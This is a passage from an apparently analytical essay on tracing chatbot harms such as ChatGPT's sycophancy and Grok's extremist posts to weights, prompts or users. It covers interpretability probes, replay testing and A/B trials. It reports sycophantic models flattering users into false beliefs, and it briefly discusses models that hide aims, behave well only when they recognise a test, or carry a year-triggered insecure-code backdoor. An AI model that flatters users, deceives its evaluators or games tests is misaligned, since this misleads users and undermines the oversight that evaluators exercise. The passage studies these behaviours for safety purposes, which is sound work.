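A single direction may also leave out some of what people mean by sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. They could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others, and the pattern was similar across several model families. Many of the complaints about the April update were about ChatGPT calling people geniuses, which is praise. Comparing the two versions using only a direction for agreement, like the one Yang and colleagues extracted from their A/B questions, might therefore have understated the change.

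Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by its apparent motive. They tested Gemma 2 on 948 situations involving social pressure, with prompts that gave it a persona that was warm and accommodating, flattering, or anxious to avoid conflict. A simple probe on the activations identified the type of sycophancy every time from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that read only the answers identified it 57.8% of the time.

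That result alone could mean only that the model's activations reflect which persona prompt it received. The researchers therefore repeated the test without persona prompts, using situations designed to bring out each type, and the probe was still 96.7% accurate. But those situations also differed, so the probe may have been detecting the kind of pressure the user applied. The activations show that the model distinguishes the three circumstances, but they are weaker evidence that it has three separate motives for giving in.

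Jain and colleagues also found that adding the directions for the flattering persona to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour that the persona prompt caused. But removing the same directions from a run with the prompt changed the output by less than 7%. The model apparently carries the same information in several places, so removing it from one leaves the others intact. An engineer could therefore find a direction that reliably causes flattery and still be unable to stop flattery by removing it.

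### Turning activations into text

With probes and persona vectors, researchers can find only what they think to look for. Methods that describe activations in words might reveal something nobody had thought of. One such method found "rabbit" in a model's activations at the end of a line of verse, before the model had written the word.

Barez and colleagues describe two earlier approaches, Patchscopes and LatentQA. Patchscopes gives a model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces its activation at the question mark with one from another run. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to name whatever the inserted activation represents. But the model was never trained to interpret activations inserted this way, so the result can be distorted. LatentQA addresses this by training a second model on activations paired with questions and answers.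 For example, when the first model processes an instruction to show "triumphant hubris", the second learns to predict from the activations that the reply will sound self-assured.

A fluent description may still be a guess, because the second model can infer roughly what text the first one was reading and then explain that text, as any reader could. Barez and colleagues report that this problem is severe and common in existing systems. It would be hard to notice in a case like Brooks's, where a description such as "the assistant is flattering a user who believes he has made a discovery" could come from the transcript alone. If it did, it would add nothing to what a human reviewer could see. There is also little evidence yet that such tools help automated investigators. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, the tools gave no clear advantage over questioning the model.

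Anthropic is putting more effort into tools that translate a model's activations into text. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team would concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months and put less effort into fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult. Work on the translation tools was going better, and they are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

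A monitor can be useful without a full explanation, as the detector for bad code shows. Barez and colleagues give another example from Anthropic, which found a vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. By suppressing this awareness, Anthropic's researchers could see how the model behaved when it showed fewer signs of recognising a test, although they hadn't explained how it recognised tests.

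### An agent on live websites

Behaviour that develops over many steps is harder to explain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used real websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of possible actions, but in 32.6% of 2,071 actions it invented something that wasn't on the list. Asked to find a used Tesla on CarMax, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, when it could have clicked on "Shop".

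A probe on the activations could partly predict these mistakes before the model had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe scored the invented one as more likely to be a mistake about 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into mistakes. If those rates held for 1,000 actions, 326 of them invented, steering would correct about 277 mistakes and introduce 47 new ones, leaving 96.

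That result is good for a practical repair, but the direction lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions, so it probably depended on the format as well as on the tendency to invent things. The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible. Their best adjustment to selected parts corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes, which suggests that the computation is spread widely across the model.

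The model's decisions also came from different sources. Disrupting its representation of the action list usually changed its choice when the answer appeared only in that list. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same answer earlier and could recover it from its history.

A more basic difficulty is finding two runs to compare. Many causal tests need inputs that differ in one respect, such as "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" in an otherwise identical sentence. Once an agent takes a different action, it sees a different page, and the runs soon have little in common. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list, the agent invented one in only 38% of cases, and the two runs could no longer be compared after a single step. Conversations have the same problem, because users respond to what the chatbot just wrote.

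### Which limits better tools could remove

Barez and colleagues group many of these difficulties as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". One is that explanations are often incomplete. They imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though there may be one in the other 70%. Researchers would reduce this risk by examining more of the model and by reporting exactly what they examined.

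The computing required is another obstacle. Training one kind of circuit-tracing tool for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours, and leading models are far larger. Methods that need less computing would help, as would better ways to summarise what a model does over a long exchange.

The field also lacks agreed standards for judging an explanation. Researchers may score one method on how well it reconstructs activations and another on how well a circuit reproduces an answer, so the results are hard to compare. Even careful explanations can turn out to be wrong or incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn a type of algebra. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both had left something out. These networks were tiny and their task was exactly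 defined, whereas flattery is loosely defined and occurs in much larger models. Testing methods on shared models with known mechanisms would at least show which methods find the right answer.

Better tools can't recover information that the weights never contained. Suppose that an update combines new user ratings with fresher data, and that their effects simply add up:

θ_new = θ_old + Δ_ratings + Δ_data.

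If one weight rises by 3, the ratings may have contributed 2 and the data 1, or the other way round. Comparing the two versions of the model reveals only the total change. To separate the two effects, a developer would need more information, such as weights saved between the two steps.

Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data for their three models came from larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training. Human ratings at one company may therefore have made another developer's model more sycophantic before that developer collected any ratings. Yang and colleagues had the weights and most of the training data for every stage, but they couldn't trace this influence because the commercial developers haven't published how they trained their models.

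## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six cases differ most in where the harmful change was, and that largely determined what inspection could find and what a repair could undo.

| Case | What carried the change | What internals could show | Best evidence of the cause | What undoing the change achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | New weights | A stronger tendency to flatter | The rollback, which pointed to the update but to no single part of it | ChatGPT flattered less, but the restored version was sycophantic too |
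| ChatGPT's goblins | Weights, and probably reused answers in training data | Perhaps why the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt | Word counts by personality and a comparison of reward scores | Mentions fell when OpenAI retired Nerdy, then rose with GPT-5.5 |
| False beliefs in conversations | The text of the chat and the user's own beliefs | Persona drift as it happened | Simulations and experiments, which showed how it can happen but settled no single case | Outside information ended two men's beliefs |
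| Feeds on X and Facebook | Follow lists on X, authors' habits on Facebook | Why the model expected a post to draw replies | A randomised experiment on X, internal documents at Facebook | Switching off X's algorithm did not detectably change opinions |
| Grok's extremist posts | Restored instructions and public threads | Why Grok was so easy to provoke | xAI's tests with single instructions removed | The posts stopped, but jokes about them brought back the name "MechaHitler" |
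| Shared prompts and personas | Posts that people copied | Why a prompt worked | Timing and counts, which left several causes open | Spiral posts fell after GPT-4o's retirement, and Grok's images fell after a paywall |

Nobody settled any of the six cases by looking inside a model. This is limited evidence against internal inspection, because the companies' accounts don't describe any attempt at it. The cases are also all harms that people noticed in use, and a table of cases in which models had hidden aims would have looked very different.

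In the flattery and goblin cases, the unwanted tendency was in the weights and only its origin was outside them. Anyone with a copy of the April 2025 model could have asked it about bad business plans and received compliments, without any of ChatGPT's users or ratings. In X's feed, by contrast, the ranking model predicted replies, but whether those predictions changed anyone's opinions depended on the scoring formula, the accounts available and the reader. Grok's posts depended on the restored instructions, although training probably made such posts easier to trigger. The false beliefs and the shared prompts also involved both a tendency in the weights and people who extended its effects.

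Each repair worked only to the extent that it reached the place where the change was stored. Retiring the Nerdy prompt left the goblin habit in the weights, and deleting Grok's instructions left the jokes on the web. On X, the change probably persisted in users' follow lists. A University of St. Gallen summary gives these lists as the reason switching the algorithm off had no effect, but Gauthier and colleagues write only that the lists help explain it.

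### The same weights in two settings

The general argument behind these differences is short. Let H(θ, s) be the amount of harm that a model with weights θ causes in a setting s, which includes its instructions, its users and everything else outside the weights. Suppose that the same weights cause different amounts of harm in two settings:

H(θ, s₁) ≠ H(θ, s₂).

If the same weights cause different amounts of harm in two deployments, no function of the weights alone can give both amounts, because it has only one value for those weights. Better tools for reading the weights would not change this. If xAI's account is right, Grok on 7 July 2025 is an example, because its weights were the same before and after the code change.

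Engineers have seen this problem in other machines. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The MAX version differed in key ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed. The parallel is imperfect because the subsystem changed along with the aircraft, but regulators could have made the same mistake with an unchanged subsystem.

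Live activations depend on the input as well as the weights, but even they may not distinguish a harmful use from a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email and a legitimate one may both mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. If a marketer and a criminal send the model the same request, its activations are the same, so it cannot refuse the criminal without also refusing the marketer, even though only the criminal's email does harm.

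The argument doesn't apply when the harm is the same in every setting. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. A developer can still refuse to generate any such images, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off. X could have made the same choice during the Grok image wave.

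The argument also does not show how much the setting matters. If harm varied by only 1% between realistic settings, the weights would give a good estimate of it. A proof from the weights that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, whatever the input, would hold in every setting, but no current method can produce such a proof for a large chatbot.

### Different histories, the same weights

The weights also do not show how training produced them. In each step of training, an algorithm calculates how every example in a small batch would change the weights, then applies the average. Suppose the two examples in one batch would raise a weight by 2 and 4, and those in another batch would raise it by 1 and 5. Both batches raise it by 3, so nobody could tell from the weight which batch the developer had used.

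Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that such substitutions are possible with standard models and datasets. They studied how a company can make a model forget someone's data, for example after a request under privacy law. Some methods count as successful if the new weights are close to those that training without the data would have produced. Thudi and colleagues object that the original weights may already pass this test, because the company can replace the person's data in its training log with other examples that have nearly the same effect. It can then leave the model unchanged and claim to have removed the data. They conclude that an auditor has to examine the procedure and cannot rely on the resulting weights.

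Such substitutes are extremely rare, however. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, consider how much of the space of possible data would imitate a given example to within a tolerance ε. Under certain assumptions, the upper limit shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With invented values of d = 12 and r = 2, the exponent is 5, so demanding a match ten times closer makes the limit 100,000 times smaller. Ordinary data would almost never match by chance, and a forger would need such unusual examples that a statistical test could expose them. But the test is run on the batches that the company says it used, so it too depends on training records.

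For a case like ChatGPT's flattery, exact forgeries matter less than a looser kind of ambiguity. The investigators wanted to explain a behaviour, and many different sets of weights can produce the same flattery. Suppose they suspect either the user ratings (A) or the fresher data (B). Bayes' rule gives the odds after they have studied the weights:

P(A | θ) / P(B | θ) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(θ | A) / P(θ | B)].

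If both causes would have been about equally likely to produce these weights, the last fraction is close to 1 and inspection barely changes the odds. Inspection can help a lot if the two causes leave different traces, but to recognise those traces, investigators need to know what each cause would have done to the model. The most reliable way to find out is to train the model both ways.

### Models that change their own data

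A branch of machine learning theory studies these loops. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the example of forecasts of light traffic, which attract drivers to the road. They trace this concern back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible for this reason.

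Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with weights θ. The model's average error after release is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the error on one data point z. The weights appear twice, because they determine the predictions and also change the data. Perdomo and colleagues add that whoever releases the model generally doesn't know D.

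Their biased coin example can also be restated as a hypothetical feed. Two equal-sized groups of users see political videos. Without the feed's influence, group A would watch 70% of them and group B 30%. The model predicts 50% + θ for A and 50% − θ for B, and the feed promotes videos based on those predictions. This raises A's actual rate by a quarter of θ and lowers B's by the same amount.

| Model | Prediction for group A | Actual rate after release | Average squared error |
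|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before the feed | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest possible error after release | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Retraining moves θ from 0.20 to 0.25, then to 0.2625 and on towards 0.267. At that value, the predictions match the outcomes and further retraining changes nothing, a condition Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the new data fit the model even though a better one may exist.

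In this example, the model with the lowest error is wrong about both groups. It exaggerates the difference between them, which pushes them apart and makes their behaviour easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The steering model does best only once it can influence people. On data recorded while the first model was running, it would have the highest error of the three, 0.210. Evaluators would therefore reject it if they tested it on old data, but favour it if they ran a live trial.

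The factor of a quarter describes the users, so nobody could find it in θ. The argument from identical weights applies here too. The steering model has an error of 0.170 after release, but the same model would have an error of 0.250 if the feed had no influence on the users.

The same framework covers people who adapt on purpose, such as the publishers who wrote angrier posts to suit Facebook's formula. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, includes adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an input slightly to get a different result. People who reword a prompt until it gets past a filter do much the same.

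The basic theory assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same data. The follow lists on X contradict this, since one chronological feed showed different posts depending on which feed people had used before. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the response depend on the current state of the population as well. In simple notation,

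dₜ₊₁ = T(θ, dₜ),

where dₜ is the state at time t and T describes how people respond. This version explains why rollbacks can disappoint. A company can restore the old θ, but the next state also depends on dₜ, which includes the follows and habits that people acquired under the withdrawn model.

The theory gives fewer guarantees for chatbots than for simple predictors. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and the error function is smooth and bowl-shaped. The proof doesn't cover large neural networks, whose error functions aren't bowl-shaped. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar result for a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously, provided that in the long run they do about as well as the best fixed model would have. Even then, stability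 means only that retraining has stopped changing the model, so a stable feed can still be harmful.

### Why the blame may not divide

When a model and a loop both contribute to a harm, it is natural to ask how much each contributed. There may be no single answer. Suppose that these invented figures are the numbers of users harmed per 10,000:

| | No feedback loop | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 3 |
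| Flattering model | 5 | 40 |

The flattering model adds 4 cases by itself and the loop adds 2, but together they add 39. Of these, 33 occur only when both are present. The flattering model therefore adds 37 cases when the loop is already there, and the loop adds 35 when the model is already flattering.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could arrive:

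- model: (4 + 37) / 2 = 20.5
- loop: (2 + 35) / 2 = 18.5.

The shares add up to 39, as they should. But the rule splits the 33 shared cases evenly between the two sides as a convention for treating the factors equally, and no measurement supports that split over any other.

The separate differences are more useful to a company choosing a repair. Replacing the model while keeping the loop would prevent 37 cases, and breaking the loop while keeping the model would prevent 35. Doing both would prevent 39, not the sum of 72. Finding any of these numbers requires observing all four combinations of model and loop, or estimating them well. xAI could make a similar comparison by deleting lines from a prompt, but OpenAI would have had to retrain GPT-4o several times.

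These shares also don't establish who is responsible. Users are part of a feedback loop, so a company could partly blame them for 18.5 of the 39 cases, even though the company chose to release the model and keep the loop running. Kroll and colleagues warn against shifting blame in this way. They borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide.

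### Objections

The weights determine the probability of every answer to every possible input, so running the model is enough to find out how it would reply in any given conversation. But which conversations take place, and what people do after reading the replies, depends on the people. Even knowing the full rule followed by the flattering bot that Chandra and colleagues simulated isn't enough to predict which users it will mislead.

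Developers could simulate the users who are missing from the weights, and simulated users have already exposed manipulation that standard tests missed. But how well this works depends on how closely the simulation matches real users, which developers can't learn from the weights. In the feed example, a developer who assumed that users were immune to influence would expect an error of 0.250 from the steering model and wouldn't understand why it won the live trial.

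Navaie (2026) also points out, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, that the possible inputs and outputs of a capable AI system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish that it is safe. Navaie doesn't conclude that testing is pointless. Clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient either, but they still make claims about a treatment more reliable. Simulation can therefore reduce, but probably not eliminate, what a company has to learn from the public.

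The setting matters much more in some cases than in others. That difference isn't trivial, though a sceptic could rightly call the general argument trivial, since a tool's effects obviously depend on how people use it. ChatGPT flattered people on almost any topic, whereas Grok seemed normal in private chats while the public version was praising Hitler. In the table of invented figures, knowing that the model is the flattering one still leaves the harm anywhere between 5 and 40.

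Few researchers would claim that weights alone explain every harm, so refuting that claim doesn't discredit interpretability. The limits of inspecting weights still matter in practice if companies ignore them. Kroll and colleagues argue that companies do, for example by treating a model's scores on tests of bias or toxicity as evidence that a product is safe.

The most important objection is that the other methods can miss an aim that a model hides. Such a model may behave well in every test, and Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust against this. User ratings, A/B tests and conversation logs share this weakness because they all record behaviour. Navaie notes that passing a test could itself be a sign of deception in such a model.

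This objection is right, and it limits what the six cases can show. None of them gives any sign of a hidden aim, but investigators who counted words and compared prompts would have been unlikely to find one. In the audit of Claude, only the teams with access to the weights and training data uncovered its secret aim, which suggests that such access can matter. But a hidden aim causes harm only when the model acts on it, and whether it does can depend on the setting, as with the model that wrote insecure code depending on the year in its prompt.

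### Is safety a property of models or of systems?

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, a property of a whole system that can't be inferred from its parts. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) illustrate this view with a self-driving car. Its safety depends on how the driving software works with the brakes, whether the system keeps the required braking distance, and whether dashboard alerts give the driver working feedback. An accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

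Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's lessons to AI in 2022. One lesson is that organisations that outsource part of the development may find it harder to define safety goals and control the system. Kroll and colleagues cite later work by Dobbe to support a sharper criticism, that many AI safety methods wrongly equate safety with better functioning and leave the responsibility to front-line developers or users.

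*Unsafe at any AUC* is named after Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety, *Unsafe at any Speed*, and the area under the curve, a common measure of model performance. Its main example of safe parts forming an unsafe whole is Chernobyl, where investigators found no component that had failed. Kroll and colleagues accept that responsible design requires good model-level results, but deny that such results establish safety. They count interpretability among the methods that shift the job of noticing risks to operators and users. They propose organisational changes instead, such as giving internal critics enough independence and authority to affect decisions. The testers who felt that something was off about ChatGPT's April update were able to say so, but OpenAI released it anyway.

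Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than their title suggests. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They think studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. A chatbot flattering a user into a false belief is closer to this case than to phishing. To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences outside the model, such as email scanners. They also expect it to be easier to identify a malicious account from hundreds of its queries than to judge each query as it arrives.

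Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from a different worry. The April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that many of the risks of AI come from nobody understanding how the models work. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan that could reveal a tendency to lie, a drive for power or a vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems and scan it again. Amodei writes that behaviour alone is unreliable evidence of deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists.

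Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that he thought even a small one might contain a billion concepts. He strongly expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027.

Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. Amodei is asking what tendencies a model has, while Leveson's approach assesses whether a system that contains the model will cause harm. A perfect scan could reveal a tendency to flatter without predicting how the flattery will affect a particular user. A well-run company could still release a model with an aim that nobody had noticed.

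Kroll and colleagues disagree with Amodei about which dangers deserve attention. They reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future inventions, especially where it distracts from systems already in use. Amodei's case rests largely on future models, which he expected to match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. The six cases can't settle this disagreement because they all involve products already in use and harms that somebody could see.

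In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that developers have to work out which is best in each case. OpenAI had to change the model to remove its tendency to flatter. xAI could stop Grok's posts by deleting instructions, although making Grok harder to provoke would probably take training. On X, neither changing the model nor changing the system around it would remove accounts from users' follow lists.

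## Experiments and records that test the whole system

A company that wants to know whether a harm came from its model, its software or its users can change one of them and see what happens. It can do this with saved conversations, simulated users or the public. Records of real use and training help it decide what to change, and outsiders can do some of this work without the company's help.

### Replaying saved conversations

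In a replay, a company takes a past conversation, deletes the chatbot's last answer and has a different version of the system answer the same message. Since the conversation up to that point is the same, if the new answers differ by more than chance, the cause is whatever the company changed.

OpenAI has started using replay before releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a test on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They randomly sampled one model's conversations, had its successor write the final answer, and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they graded real answers the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

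Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, in which the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, got 7 right. Replay was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 answers, but the actual figure was 32.1. Across all 20 categories, its forecasts for that model were no better than assuming nothing would change.

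To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model was the same, so the rates should have matched those in real use. Where they didn't, the replay software had caused the difference. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Anyone who uses replay to investigate a harm should start with the same check.

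Replay also partly answers the worry that a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 99 to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations. A model with a hidden aim would therefore have little sign that a replay was a test. But if it acted on that aim only once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million would probably miss it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of detection at about one case in 200,000 messages.

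### Separating two suspects

Companies often change several things at once. Suppose that one releases a new model and switches on memory in the same month. It can replay the same conversations with all four combinations and count the flattering answers. These results are invented:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 11% | 12% |
| New model | 13% | 18% |

Memory adds 1 point with the old model and 5 points with the new one. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

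(18 − 13) − (12 − 11) = 4 points.

Without an interaction, the two effects would add up to 3 points, but together they add 7. Switching memory off would remove 5 of those points, and restoring the old model would remove 6, so the repairs overlap, as in the earlier example of the flattering model and the feedback loop.

An interaction takes more data to measure than a simple difference, because it combines the chance variation of four numbers. With 10,000 answers in each cell, the margin of error on this 4-point interaction is about 1.3 points. With 1,000 answers it is about 4.2 points, so the company couldn't be sure that there was an interaction.

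Real models differ in how they respond to memory. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. The profile increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more agreeable when given the students' actual conversations. Excessive agreement therefore depends on both the model and the context it receives.

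Replay normally regenerates one answer, and more data can't show how the person who wrote the original messages would have responded to it. The earlier answers in the transcript come from the original system, so a long flattering conversation may lead even a normally candid model to flatter the user. Replaying only the first message of each conversation avoids this, but leaves out everything that builds up later. OpenAI's sample also excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed the use of their data.

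Tools create another difficulty, because repeating a web search or rereading a file may give a different result. For internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools, giving it access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. Another model did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones.

### Keeping some users on the old version

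To learn how people respond to a change, a company has to let some of them use it. A staged release starts as an A/B test, in which some users stay on the old version. Most such tests are short, but keeping that group on the old version for months lets the company detect harms that develop slowly, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

Comparing everyone before and after a release is a poor substitute for a randomised experiment. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's lifetime than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt, and some from what people asked about. Two random groups observed at the same time are exposed to the same news, seasons and exam periods, so these can't explain a difference between the groups.

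Rare harms need very large groups. Suppose that the old version harms a share p₁ of users and the new one a share p₂. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Recorded harm, old version | Recorded harm, new version | Users needed per group |
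|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10,000 | 200 in 10,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.3 million |
| 11 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 | 1.8 million |

With 235,000 users in each group, the company can expect about 24 harmed users on the old version and 47 on the new one. With 10,000 in each group, it can expect about one and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small A/B test can therefore look reassuring even when the new version doubles the rate of a serious harm.

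The last row describes the same harm as the second, but measured with an automated grader that wrongly flags 10 in every 10,000 harmless users. These errors add 10 to both rates. The real difference is still one user in 10,000, but detecting it takes nearly eight times as many users. Improving the grader may be much cheaper than recruiting another 1.5 million users.

Separate groups also have to stay separate. If users share prompts or write posts for one another, a change in one group affects the other, as in the case of Facebook's publishers. The company can reduce this by assigning whole communities to a version, but people in one community resemble each other, so each adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

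1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of a community and ρ measures how alike its members are. With communities of 1,000 and a ρ of only 0.001, the 235,000 users become about 470,000. Even this fails when influence crosses communities, as it does with a national news story.

A long test also exposes people to whichever version turns out to be worse. The company should decide in advance how much harm would end the test. If staff instead check the results every day and stop at the first significant difference, they will raise false alarms far more often than 5% of the time.

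### Summaries of real conversations

A company can measure a harm in an experiment only after thinking of it. Anthropic finds out what people are doing with a chatbot by using Clio, a tool that analyses large numbers of conversations without showing them to staff. A model writes a short description of each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and another model summarises each group without identifying details. Researchers read the summaries and see how large each group is.

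Studying real conversations can reveal patterns that nobody would have put in a test. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who asked Claude for every message to send in a romance. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours".

Clio finds patterns but doesn't establish their causes. Even if a group of similar conversations doubles in size after an update, the update may have attracted different users. Combining Clio with a staged release would help, because the company could then compare summaries from the two random groups of users.

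A grader that reads only the conversation may also underestimate the danger. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a model rated the safety of financial and health advice from 1 to 7, with and without information about the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, the same advice scored about 5 ("safe") without that information and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. Adding the details that users said they would normally mention did not close the gap. The researchers did not check the grader against a large set of human ratings, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The result suggests that a company could count a conversation as harmless because the user never mentioned being in debt.

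### What the ratings reward

When a harm may come from training, investigators can examine the ratings and rewards directly. OpenAI did this when it compared reward scores for answers with and without goblins, but it already knew which word to search for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out what raters reward without choosing the words first.

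They start with pairs of answers from which a person has picked a favourite. For each pair, they proceed as follows:

1. They convert both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to express these differences through 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
3. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers drop descriptions that don't predict where the feature appears.
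4. A regression estimates how each feature affects the choice:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, α is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer answers. If β is 0.5, one extra unit of the feature raises a 50% chance of winning to about 62%.

The results differed greatly between seven collections of ratings. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because voters preferred the answer with unsafe content. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points, whereas Reddit users favoured critical answers. A company that mixes such collections may not know which preference its model will pick up.

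An audit like this can lead directly to a fix. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not get worse.

The features correlate with winning, but they may not be what people cared about. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chances by 34 points, apparently because it was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject. The method also can't detect a preference for a quality if the two answers never differ in it. For example, if both answers in every pair flatter the user equally, the ratings contain no information about flattery.

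This method uses an interpretability tool to analyse text, not the chatbot's internals. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) goes further by presenting a reward model whose score depends on readable internal features, so researchers can see which features raise or lower it. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

Automated judges need the same scrutiny, because many now score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for well-meant values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead a judge to favour sycophancy. They then trained a small Llama model with criteria that stressed selected values or played them down. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the experiment shows that criteria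 based on well-meant values can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

### Simulated users

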